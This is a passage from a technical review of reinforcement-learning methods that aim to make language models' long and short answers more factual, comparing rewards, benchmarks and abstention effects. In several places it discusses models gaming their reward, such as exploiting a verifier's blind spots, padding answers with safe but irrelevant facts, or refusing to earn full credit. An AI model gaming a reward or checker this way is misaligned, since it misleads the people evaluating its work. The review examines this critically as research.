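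Before training starts, the pre-trained model answers about 13,000 prompts. A second model splits the answers into claims, and a third, Qwen2.5 72B, checks each claim against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. For each prompt, Li and colleagues remove duplicates and minor details from the supported claims, leaving a checklist of about 11 facts that a good answer should include. They also use supported and refuted claims from all the prompts to train a self-assessment model, a copy of the pre-trained model, to estimate the probability that a claim is true without looking anything up.

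During training, another model compares each new answer with its checklist. If the answer agrees with $C$ of the facts, contradicts $X$ and omits $M$, the factual part of the reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{fact}}(y)=\frac14\cdot\frac{C}{C+X+M}+\frac14\cdot\frac{C}{C+X}+\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}q(a)$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of claims in the answer and $q(a)$ is the self-assessment model's probability that claim $a$ is true. The first fraction measures coverage of the checklist, the second measures accuracy on the checklist facts that the answer mentions, and the last term is the average of $q(a)$ over all claims in the answer. Li and colleagues chose these weights after comparing several combinations. Other, smaller terms reward general quality and penalize excessive length.

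Suppose the checklist for Einstein has ten facts, and a biography states six correctly, gets one wrong and omits three. Coverage is 60% and checklist accuracy is 86%. If the self-assessment model gives the biography's claims an average probability of 0.8, the reward is about 0.76. General facts about physics can raise the supported-claim count, but they can't raise coverage because they aren't on the checklist. They can still raise the average probability, so the reward doesn't entirely prevent padding.

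Scoring an answer takes 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.9 for a parallel version of VeriScore on the same two processors. The preparation takes about 20 hours, but researchers can reuse the results in later training runs.

Li and colleagues tested KLCF on several versions of Qwen2.5. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 64, capped at 1. For the win rates, GPT-4.1 compared answers with those from the model before reinforcement learning.

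| Reward used with GRPO | FActScore, biographies | Precision, LongFact | Recall, LongFact | Win rate, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.7% | 76.0% | 40.3% | – |
| FActScore | 57.6% | 78.0% | 40.6% | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 75.7% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| KLCF | 55.7% | 78.3% | 66.8% | 79.3% |

KLCF raised recall on LongFact from the equivalent of about 26 supported claims per answer to about 43, and raised precision by 2 points. A reward based on FActScore alone improved precision by about as much but added almost no correct content. The closest competitor, which adds a bonus for the number of claims to FActScore, came within 3 points of KLCF on precision and 2 on recall. Most of the extra content may therefore come from rewarding quantity, with or without a checklist.

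Li and colleagues trained the pre-trained 14B model with each part of the reward separately and found that the two had opposing effects. With the checklist alone, LongFact recall rose from 61% to 73%, but precision fell from 68.5% to 67.2%. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes the same weakness in rewards that count only how many required points an answer covers, because the rest of the text can be poor without lowering the score. With self-assessment alone, precision reached 79.3%, but GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers only 36.8% of the time. Using both parts gave 70.4% precision, 78% recall and a win rate of 94.6%. That win rate is less impressive than it looks, because the opponent had no instruction training and GPT-4.1 judged partly on comprehensiveness.

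KLCF also improved a version of the model that doesn't reason before answering, raising its LongFact precision from 78.8% to 80.8% and its recall from 41% to 69%. A factuality reward can therefore work without a reasoning step. All the trained models in Chen and colleagues' comparison reason first, so their results can't show how much that step contributes.

### When the model's knowledge is wrong

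Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong, and that using it as a standard could reinforce its mistakes. They rely on the Wikipedia check to limit this risk. The check protects the checklist fairly well, because a false claim gets onto the list only if Qwen2.5 72B wrongly accepts it. The checklist can still be incomplete, because it omits any fact that the pre-trained model had learned but did not mention in its answer. Stating such a fact later earns no credit for coverage.

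The self-assessment model is more vulnerable. Suppose the pre-trained model has learned that Einstein taught at Harvard. If this claim is among the refuted examples, the self-assessment model can learn to reject it. Otherwise it has to judge the claim from the same stored knowledge that produced the error, and may well assign a high probability that the claim is true. Training would then encourage the model to repeat the mistake, whereas a reward based on web search might catch it.

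The 14B self-assessment model judged 83% of claims correctly on a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, only 2 points more than the pre-trained model did with a few examples. Its training data excluded claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted, so it had no examples of the obscure claims that later count as unsupported in evaluation. These excluded claims made up 17% of the 14B model's claims, while refuted claims made up only 4%.

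Training still produced an overall improvement despite these weaknesses. As the pre-trained 14B model was trained, the average estimated probability rose from about 0.85 to 0.95, and measured precision rose by 2 points on LongFact and 14 on biographies. But averages can't show whether training strengthened particular false beliefs. Researchers could test this by collecting false claims that the self-assessment model gives a high probability and checking whether the model states them more often after training.

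### One checker and no human judges

A reward based on web search has blind spots, and Chen and colleagues recognize that their model may have adapted to VeriScore's. As a partial safeguard, they ran VeriScore with different models in training and in the final evaluation, and they used Llama 3.1 8B as the judge in training and GPT-4o in the evaluation. This makes it less likely that the model learned the quirks of one judge or verifier.

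Both versions of VeriScore share some problems. Under either one, a model can improve its score by replacing obscure facts with widely repeated ones. Testing the trained model with a different kind of checker would therefore be more informative than testing it with the other version. For Mask-DPO, the gain was much smaller on FActScore than on the checker used in training. KLCF has a similar problem, since Qwen2.5 72B labelled the claims used to build the reward and also verified the claims in the final tests.

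If VeriScore's error rates in the human audit by Amatya and colleagues also applied to Chen and colleagues' results, true precision would have risen from about 63% to 77%, a gain of 14 points instead of 23. This estimate is rough because it assumes that VeriScore makes the same kinds of error before and after training, which would be false if the model had learned to exploit VeriScore. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic checkers misjudge accuracy by different amounts for different systems, and *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found signs that superficial features of a summary can influence its score.

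Human checking would help settle the question, but Chen and colleagues did none, citing a prohibitive cost of about $4 per answer. At that price, checking all 183 test biographies from both the original and the trained model would cost about $1,500, which seems modest compared with the cost of a training run on dozens of processors. Other topics would probably cost more. Tian and colleagues paid people to check their DPO results and found that FActScore had overstated the gain in medicine. Until someone does the same for online training, the 23-point gain is best read as a gain in VeriScore precision, and the improvement in accuracy may be considerably smaller.

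## Experiments that test one training run on both formats

A cleaner way to find out whether factuality training carries over between formats is to train four copies of one model: one on short questions, one on prompts that call for long answers, one on both and one on neither. Researchers would then test all four on both formats. If $F_{\mathrm{long}}$ is factual precision in long answers, the share of the possible long-form gain that short-question training delivers is

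$$\frac{F_{\mathrm{long}}(\text{short only})-F_{\mathrm{long}}(\text{neither})}{F_{\mathrm{long}}(\text{long only})-F_{\mathrm{long}}(\text{neither})}$$

If the precision of long answers is 50% with no training, 70% after long-form training and 60% after short-question training, the share is one half. A negative share means that short-question training made long answers less precise. Swapping the formats measures how much long-form training improves short answers. The copy trained on both formats shows whether the two kinds of data help or hinder each other.

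The comparison is fair only if the copies train for the same length of time, on similar facts, with rewards that treat errors and omissions alike. A copy trained with a reward unrelated to facts also helps, since further training can change a model's answers regardless of the reward.

Four projects each carried out part of this design. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on prompts from real chatbot conversations and used the VeriScore reward from a separate team at Meta as a baseline. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) mixed short and long training data. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained on short questions alone. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained a web-searching model and compared all four conditions in one stage of its training.

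| Study | Neither | Short only | Long only | Both | Longer text tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Yes | No | Nearly | No | Biographies and other descriptions |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | Biographies and LongFact |
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Reasoning before a short answer |
| Shao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Research reports, using search |

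### One reward for any answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues call their reward Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward). They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and OpenAI's models, and kept those whose answers contained checkable facts. Most of these prompts probably call for more than a brief answer, but some may not, so the training is almost but not entirely long-form. For each prompt, they searched Google using WildChat's answer, saved up to ten web pages, and dropped the prompt if it had fewer than three.

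During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages, and Qwen3-32B compares them with the whole answer in a single pass. The reward is 1 if Qwen3-32B finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't penalize omissions or claims that the passages don't mention. Scoring runs two to four times as fast as with VeriScore because it doesn't require splitting the answer into claims.

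The long-form tests were biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of prompts about people, places and other subjects, many obscure. The short-form tests were PopQA and GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). The short-form prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" when unsure. The table gives hallucination rates, averaged over the two tests in each format, as a percentage of claims for long answers and of questions for short ones.

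| Training | Qwen3-8B, long | Qwen3-8B, short | Qwen3-4B, long | Qwen3-4B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 66.2 | 68.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 68.5 |
| GRPO, general quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 62.2 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 37.7 | 41.9 |

Binary RAR greatly reduced errors in both formats without a dedicated set of short training questions. The run that rewarded general quality made long answers less accurate and short ones slightly more accurate, so reinforcement learning by itself doesn't explain Binary RAR's gains.

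The long-form result also held up on a test that scored claims differently from the training reward, which suggests the model didn't just learn to satisfy its checker. The reward penalized only contradictions, while the test also counted unsupported claims as wrong and used OpenAI models as judges. If anything, the test favoured the VeriScore baseline, whose training used the same claim-extraction prompt as the test.

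The VeriScore reward had much less consistent effects. It cut long-form errors by about 20 points in both models, but short-form errors fell by 18 points in the larger model and only 6.5 in the smaller one. DPO also improved long-form answers more than short ones. On Qwen3-4B, it cut long-form errors by 7.5 points and barely reduced short-form errors.

One likely cause is how the rewards treat abstention. "I don't know" makes no claims, so Binary RAR finds nothing to contradict and gives it the full reward, while a reward based on the share of supported claims presumably gives it none. That can't be the whole explanation, because the VeriScore reward did reduce wrong short answers in Qwen3-8B. The comparison between the two rewards is also not entirely even, because the VeriScore runs stopped after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, as longer training damaged the models' general abilities.

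### Fewer errors without more knowledge

To separate new knowledge from new abstentions, Chen, Asai and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B twice on the same short questions, once allowing it to abstain and once instructing it to make its best guess. The figures below are percentages. Some figures for the untrained model are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates.

| Qwen3-8B | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct when made to guess |
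|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 20.2 |
| PopQA, after Binary RAR | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 20.6 |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 48.2 |
| GPQA, after Binary RAR | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 48.8 |

When it had to guess, the model did about as well after training as before. The knowledge it could use on these questions had changed little, so nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining.

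The model tended to decline questions it would have answered incorrectly. On PopQA, it declined about 47 more questions in every 100 but gave only 2.4 fewer correct answers. If it had chosen those questions at random, it would have given about 10 fewer. On GPQA, it gave 4.6 fewer correct answers, compared with about 13 fewer if it had chosen at random. The model must therefore have had some ability to tell which answers were doubtful, but it hardly used that ability before training, even when the prompt invited it to.

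The size of this improvement depends on the scoring rule. SimpleQA's F-score, applied to the PopQA results, rises only from about 21% to 25%. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the score rises from about −51 to −9 per 100 questions, which is a large improvement, but the model would still score higher by never answering.

Its long answers changed in a similar way. Biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims fell from about 21 to 5. The offline methods were generally less selective, and some also removed a quarter or more of the correct claims. It isn't clear from the totals whether the 8.6 correct claims are the same facts as before. The trained model did replace some content in one answer about American states named after royalty, where it dropped false statements about Connecticut and Rhode Island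 and added valid examples.

### Why the model keeps answering

Binary RAR gives the same reward for a correct answer and for "I don't know". If a model has a 90% chance of getting a date right, stating the date earns 0.9 on average and declining earns 1. The reward alone therefore favours declining unless the answer is certain to be correct.

What keeps the model answering is the KL penalty in GRPO, which makes it costly to move away from the original model. Suppose that the model chooses only whether to answer a question or decline, and that its answer would be right with probability $p$. If the original model answers with probability $q_0$, the best balance between reward and penalty is an answering probability $q$ that satisfies

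$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\,e^{-(1-p)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $q_0$ at 95% and $\beta$ at 0.2, the model still answers 92% of the questions on which it has a 90% chance of being right, but only 26% of those on which it has a 20% chance. Nobody has to set a confidence threshold for this to happen. A lower $\beta$ makes the model decline more at every level of confidence. GRPO rescales rewards, so these values of $\beta$ aren't comparable with the ones used in practice, but the direction is the same.

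Chen, Asai and colleagues saw the effect when they varied the penalty. At $\beta=0.001$, the model made fewer errors, but its answers were very short and uninformative, and it scored lower on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges the quality of general answers. At $\beta=0.003$, its answers stayed informative. Their main run on Qwen3-8B still used 0.001, while the Qwen3-4B run used 0.003, so the right setting probably depends on the model. They also stopped training whenever any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. Without this rule and a suitable penalty, the same reward could have produced a model that says very little.

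They credit the method's success to judging the whole answer and giving no partial credit. Three alternatives did worse on AlpacaEval: a binary reward made by cutting off VeriScore at 0.5, the share of claims without a contradiction, and a rating from 0 to 10. Because the first of these is also binary, a binary reward is not sufficient by itself. Wang and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between an all-or-nothing reward and one based on the share of supported claims, but they did not compare helpfulness. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) warns that all-or-nothing conditions can reduce the coverage that long answers need.

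### When training mixes the formats

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B on short and long tasks together. The short tasks were TriviaQA questions and mathematics problems, a quarter of which had no solution. Some long tasks supplied a document, while others required the model to answer from memory. For the memory tasks, they took TriviaQA questions that MiMo answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, and had a language model rewrite them as open-ended questions. For example, a question asking who won the men's final at Wimbledon in 2008 became a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain his nickname, "The King of Clay".

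A short answer received a reward of 1 if it was correct, 0 if it was wrong, 0.1 if the model declined to answer and −0.2 if the format was wrong. A long answer received 1 if the evidence supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for a lack of information and up to 0.2 for faulty formatting.

The table shows results for the version of the training that also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. The short-form columns give the percentages of correct and wrong answers.

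| Model | TriviaQA, correct / wrong | SimpleQA, correct / wrong | Biographies with no false claim | Biography claims correct | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 33.7 / 65.9 | 2.7 / 70.6 | 5.0% | 28.7% | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 45.4 / 28.9 | 1.8 / 13.0 | 44.2% | 75.7% | 8.0 |
| MiMo-7B, before | 36.5 / 61.5 | 1.9 / 51.1 | 1.0% | 19.1% | 19.7 |
| MiMo-7B, after | 45.9 / 27.9 | 2.2 / 14.2 | 10.0% | 27.2% | 11.3 |

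Errors fell in both formats, and the models also gave more correct answers on TriviaQA. They did not do so on SimpleQA, where Qwen3-4B ended up declining about 85% of the questions. The gain on TriviaQA may therefore come partly from the TriviaQA questions in the training data, which resemble those in the test. The models also learned to be cautious faster than they learned to answer correctly. In MiMo's training, the TriviaQA hallucination rate dropped steeply in the first 40 of 140 steps, while accuracy hardly changed until the hallucination rate had levelled off.

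The share of biographies with no false claim includes refusals, which Wang and colleagues count as correct because they contain no claims. They read the output and found that the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the biography prompts. If all of these refusals counted as correct, only about 14 of the 44 points came from actual biographies. About one in five of the biographies it wrote would then have no false claim, compared with one in twenty prompts before training. This is still an improvement, but a far smaller one than the rise from 5% to 44% suggests. For MiMo, which refused about 20%, the version of the training that ignored the reasoning raised the score from 1.0% to 21.2%, and refusals could account for nearly all of that increase.

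Refusals can also raise the percentage of correct claims, as with FActScore, so the number of correct claims is more useful. For Qwen3-4B, this number rose from about 4.8 to 6.1 per biography prompt but fell from about 20 to 14 on LongFact. The tests had only 100 prompts each, so the small rise may not be reliable.

Wang and colleagues say that the models learned caution from the short-form data and then generalized it to long answers. Their experiment can't establish this because it compares training on both formats with training on neither. Refusals in biographies could come from the short tasks, the long tasks or the combination.

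The rewards make the long tasks a plausible source of the refusals. On a short question, answering earns more on average than declining whenever the model has more than a 10% chance of being right. On a long task, a refusal contains nothing unsupported, so if the judge followed its instructions, which exempt disclaimers from needing support, it would lose at most 0.2 for its lack of information and still earn 0.8. A detailed answer would earn more on average only if the chance of all its claims passing were above 80%. With ten independent claims, each would need about a 98% chance of passing. The long-form reward thus encourages refusal much more strongly than the short-form reward for ordinary questions does, though the unsolvable mathematics problems also train refusal directly.

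Another of their experiments weakens the case for transfer from short questions. They included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in half of the training prompts and none of the test prompts. Accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Moon found that OLMo 3 similarly stopped abstaining after a one-line change to the prompt. Caution that depends on one line of a prompt seems unlikely to carry over to a request for a biography unless that request includes a similar instruction. Binary RAR also shows that a model can learn to abstain without a separate set of short questions.

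Wang and colleagues built short and open-ended versions of questions from the same source, which gave them most of what they needed to settle the matter. To complete the four conditions, they would have had to train one more model on the short tasks and another on the long tasks.

### Training on short questions alone

Fan and colleagues trained only on 6,621 short questions from two public sets. Their method, CorVer, rewards a correct final answer and also scores each sentence the model writes in reaching it. A small program extracts the subject and object of the sentence, and an index counts how often their words occur close together in Wikipedia. A sentence loses 0.2 points if the count is zero and gains 0.1 if it is 20 or more. Counts in between score −0.1 or 0. The count is a crude guide to truth, but it takes little compute. In a hand-checked sample of 700 sentences, 24% of those with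 a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20.

All six models that Fan and colleagues trained became more accurate on all five sets of short test questions. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 32.4% to 37.7%. Binary RAR, by contrast, left the accuracy of the model's best guesses unchanged. Since most of the test sets were separate from the training questions, the extra correct answers probably came from knowledge the models already had but had not been using well. But CorVer penalizes a refusal as much as a wrong answer, so some of the gain may come from guesses that replaced refusals. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many wrong answers this guessing added.

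Rewards for individual sentences improved the final answers. For Llama 3.2 3B, rewarding only correctness and format raised average accuracy from 30.3% to about 32.6%, and adding the sentence rewards raised it to 37.7%. Fan and colleagues also ran KnowRL, a method that rewards refusal when a model is uncertain, on the same questions. It lowered Qwen3-4B's average from 28.6% to 20.8%, and longer training increased refusals but not correct answers. Accuracy doesn't measure whether those refusals were appropriate.

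To see whether the model's reasoning had become more factual, Fan and colleagues applied a version of FActScore to Llama 3.2 3B's responses to 1,000 questions. After training, precision rose from 83.7% to 85.0%, and supported claims rose from 1.29 to 1.44 per response. Each set of responses contained roughly 1,600 claims, so chance could easily produce a 1.3-point difference in precision. The responses averaged fewer than two claims, so the result is weak evidence about biographies with 20 or 30 claims. It gives no sign, however, that training for short-answer accuracy made the surrounding text less precise.

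### Models that can search

DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and others, searches the web and writes reports with citations. Shao and colleagues argue that the usual way of training such open models, reinforcement learning on short, verifiable questions, "does not extend to realistic long-form tasks". They tested this on four sets of research questions, in which a judge grades each report against a checklist. The grades reflect coverage and relevance, not only factual precision.

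The table compares DR Tulu with four models trained mainly on short questions. The last column averages three of the four tests, leaving out ScholarQA because it also grades citations, which those models don't write.

| Model | Average of four tests | Average without ScholarQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools, no further training | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| ASearcher 7B | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Search-R1 7B | 14.9 | 12.4 |
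| WebExplorer 8B | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch 30B | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| DR Tulu 8B | 65.6 | 58.0 |

Two of the models trained on short questions did very badly, but the other two did much better than the untrained Qwen3-8B. Without ScholarQA, DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi shrinks from 15.6 points to about 7. The table shows that long-form training can produce a better report writer, but the models also differ in size, starting point and search tools, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training on short questions.

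A comparison within DR Tulu's training comes much closer to the ideal design. Before reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 examples, mostly of GPT-5 searching and answering. They also trained one version on only the short-answer examples and another on only the long-form ones, and tested the model with no fine-tuning. Dropping the long-form examples greatly reduced performance on every long-form test. Long-form performance was almost unchanged without the short-answer examples, but performance on short-answer tests fell, particularly on 2Wiki, whose questions require combining several facts.

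Shao and colleagues conclude that short-form training alone does not reliably transfer to long reports. Their result is better evidence than the comparison between different models, though the version trained only on short answers could be much worse than the mixed version and still be better than the untrained one. Length may also explain part of the failure, since a model trained only on brief answers will tend to write briefly and miss many items on a report's checklist, even if everything it writes is true.

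The reinforcement learning stage used only long-form prompts, so it tests the opposite direction. The reward came from checklists that a language model wrote from search results. During training, the language model added points that distinguished the trained model's better reports from its worse ones. Average accuracy on three sets of short questions rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

| Short-form test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
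|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| 2Wiki | 66.5% | 68.9% |
| WebWalkerQA | 31.9% | 39.0% |

The gain is uneven, though Shao and colleagues call it strong generalization across tasks. Most of it came from WebWalkerQA, which tests a model's ability to find information by navigating websites. The changes on SimpleQA and 2Wiki, each measured on 1,000 questions, are small enough to be due to chance. The model had also been fine-tuned on short questions, so it could already answer them briefly. Long-form training probably made it better at searching, which wouldn't help a model answering from memory.

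## What precision costs in the amount of correct content

Factuality training often makes long answers both more precise and shorter. To find out whether readers lose anything, researchers have counted words, claims and supported claims. A few have measured coverage, the share of a good answer's content that the model's answer includes. An answer can drop on one of these measures but not another, for example by making the same supported claims in fewer words.

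Suppose a user asks what Einstein won his Nobel Prize for. A good answer makes five points: the field, the year, the photoelectric effect, what that effect is, and why the committee passed over relativity. The table gives invented figures for a first draft and three revisions.

| Answer | Words | Claims | Supported claims | Points covered | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 200 | 20 | 12 | 4 of 5 | 60% |
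| False claims cut | 120 | 12 | 12 | 4 of 5 | 75% |
| False claims and side facts cut | 60 | 6 | 6 | 4 of 5 | 46% |
| Explanation replaced with safe facts about his life | 200 | 20 | 19 | 2 of 5 | 95% |

Cutting only the false claims makes the answer 40% shorter, and the reader loses nothing. Cutting the side facts as well halves the number of supported claims, but someone who only wanted to know about the prize still gets four of the five points. The version full of safe facts has by far the highest F1@20 but is the least useful answer to the question.

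In biographies, Binary RAR reduced the number of claims by more than half but hardly changed the number of correct ones, so its effect was much like cutting the false claims. Its developers didn't measure coverage, so the remaining correct claims may not be the ones a reader would most want.

Measuring coverage requires a list of reference facts. *LongRecall* (2025) defines it as

$$R(G)=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\mathbb{1}\big[C(f,G)\neq\emptyset\big]$$

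where $F$ is the list, $G$ is the set of claims in the answer, and $C(f,G)$ is the set of those claims that establish fact $f$. Sometimes several claims establish a fact only in combination, which makes the check laborious, because an answer with 20 claims has about a million possible combinations.

Deciding what belongs on the list is harder still. *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes three existing approaches: setting a target number of facts, as F1@K does, listing the subtopics of the question, and taking facts from source documents. Its own method uses source documents and gives more weight to facts that are relevant and salient. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) calls a target number a coarse heuristic, and points out that an answer can favour one viewpoint by what it omits. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended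 Generation* (2026) objects that a flat list of facts can't represent order or grouping, so an account of a war that includes every battle but puts them in the wrong order could still get full marks.

### Rewarding answers for covering a checklist

*From Refuse to Richness* describes an experiment in which a team from Peking University and Xiaomi rewarded coverage directly. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted a checklist for every question. Another model merged the two drafts, removed duplicates and kept at most 25 points, each either required or optional. If an answer covers $r_c$ of the $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of the $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage score is

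$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if } r_c<r_t\\[6pt]0.8+0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if } r_c=r_t\end{cases}$$

or simply 0.8 if the answer covers every required point and there are no optional ones. An answer with seven of ten required points scores 0.56, however many optional points it adds.

The team also gave each answer a support score $G$, which is 1 if a judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentences and 0 otherwise. This is much stricter than factual precision, since one such sentence in thirty gives a score of 0. They then compared five rewards. In the formulas, $F$ is now the number of supported sentences, and $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.

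| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Support only | $G$ |
| Support, detail and preference | $G+0.1\log(1+F)+0.1W$ |
| Support and checklist | $0.5G+0.5C$ |
| Support, checklist and preference | $0.5G+0.4C+0.1W$ |
| Checklist only | $C$ |

The reward for support, detail and preference adapts Meta's reward but replaces precision with the all-or-nothing score $G$, so experiments with it don't test Meta's version.

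The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with a document to answer from, and the rest were real chatbot requests without one. The team tested the models on LongFact, biographies written from memory, biographies written with the Wikipedia article supplied, and FACTS Grounding, a set of questions about supplied documents. The results therefore mix errors about the world with errors about the supplied documents.

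The team also tested the models on CL-bench and creative writing, which the training did not target. CL-bench grades answers with task-specific checklists. For creative writing, GPT-4.1 compared each text with one from a fixed opponent. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
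| None | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Support only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Support, detail and preference | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Support and checklist | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| Support, checklist and preference | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Checklist only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but cut coverage by more than a quarter. Rewarding the checklist alone raised coverage but reduced support. Rewarding detail and preference made answers longer but did not bring coverage back to its original level. This fits the Meta ablation, where a bonus for detail led the model to add true but less relevant statements. The reward that combined support, checklist and preference improved every measure in the table, but support rose less than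 half as much as when it was rewarded alone.

Support-only training halved the win rate in creative writing, which suggests that a tendency to say less can carry over to tasks with few facts to get wrong. The high win rate after checklist-only training is harder to interpret, because that model wrote more than twice as many factual sentences as the untrained one in the main tests, and GPT-4.1 may simply have picked the longer texts. The changes on CL-bench are small.

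With the combined reward, the Llama model also improved on every measure except the number of factual sentences, which fell from 19.4 to 17.8. Its share of fully supported answers rose from 0.206 to 0.382, and its coverage rose from 0.364 to 0.461. The two rewards without a checklist each raised the share of fully supported answers to about 0.5 but cut coverage to roughly 0.2. The paper's summary and detailed results give different values for some of these figures and differ on which of those two rewards cut coverage more, but they show the same overall pattern.

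In early support-only runs with the Llama model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. The team then penalized answers that were too short to judge. Without this penalty, coverage would probably have fallen further.

### Where the coverage was lost

The averages probably overstate how much correct content Qwen3-4B lost through support-only training. The table shows the four tests separately and averages the scores from the two models that judged the answers.

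| Test | Fully supported, before | Fully supported, after | Coverage, before | Coverage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| LongFact | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Biographies with the article | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Biographies from memory | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

The test of writing biographies from memory accounts for about 70% of the average fall in coverage. But coverage on that test dropped to around 0.04 under all five rewards, including the one that rewarded only coverage, so the reward for support can't be the main reason for the drop. Excluding that test, support-only training lowered average coverage from 0.48 to 0.43, and the combined reward raised it to 0.65.

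On LongFact, the test most relevant to unaided writing, support-only training nearly doubled one model's share of fully supported answers and cut the number of factual sentences from 23 to 20, with no loss of coverage. The Llama model's coverage, however, fell from 0.22 to 0.13. The same reward can therefore remove mostly errors from one model's answers but a good deal of useful content from another's.

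Small differences in coverage deserve little weight because the results depend on which model does the scoring. On biographies with the article supplied, Gemini's scores imply that support-only training reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage from 0.82 to 0.68, but scores from GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, imply that it rose from 0.36 to 0.53. The team also used the same method to write the checklists for training and the main tests, so some of the gain from checklist rewards may come from learning what GPT-5.4 and Gemini tend to include, although the better results on CL-bench suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

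### Writing from the reliable steps

A checklist reward encourages a model to add missing content. Luo and colleagues instead train a model to tag each step of its own reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write its answer from the reliable steps. The trained model doesn't need to search for anything to do this. Its training examples are built from VeriScore labels and GPT-5's rewritten answers.

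The tags affect what the model writes. When Luo and colleagues randomly changed "unreliable" tags to "reliable", answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. Removing either the tags or the selective rewriting from training made the results worse.

They measured precision and recall on five sets of prompts and combined them into F1@K. In F1@K, recall reflects the amount of supported content, not how fully a response covers the question. The table gives the averages in percent.

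| Model and training | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Abstention | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| Reliability tags | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| VeriScore reward | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Binary RAR | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| Abstention | 26.7 | 25.4 | 24.2 |
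| Reliability tags | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

For Qwen3-8B, reliability tags raised precision by 10.6 points and lowered recall by 6.4 points. If recall is proportional to the number of supported claims, the model lost about 8% of its supported claims and 43% of its unsupported ones, which is roughly one supported claim lost for every three or four unsupported ones. A second training stage, in which Qwen3-8B learned from the larger Qwen3-14B, brought recall back up to 76.8% and lowered precision by only about a point.

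The cap on recall may hide some of the loss of correct content. An answer that goes from 60 supported claims to 30 shows no change in recall if $K$ is 30. Qwen3-14B's answers became 61% shorter after training with reliability tags, yet its recall fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%. Its original answers may have been very wordy, but some may also have had more than $K$ supported claims. The raw counts of supported claims would help distinguish these explanations.

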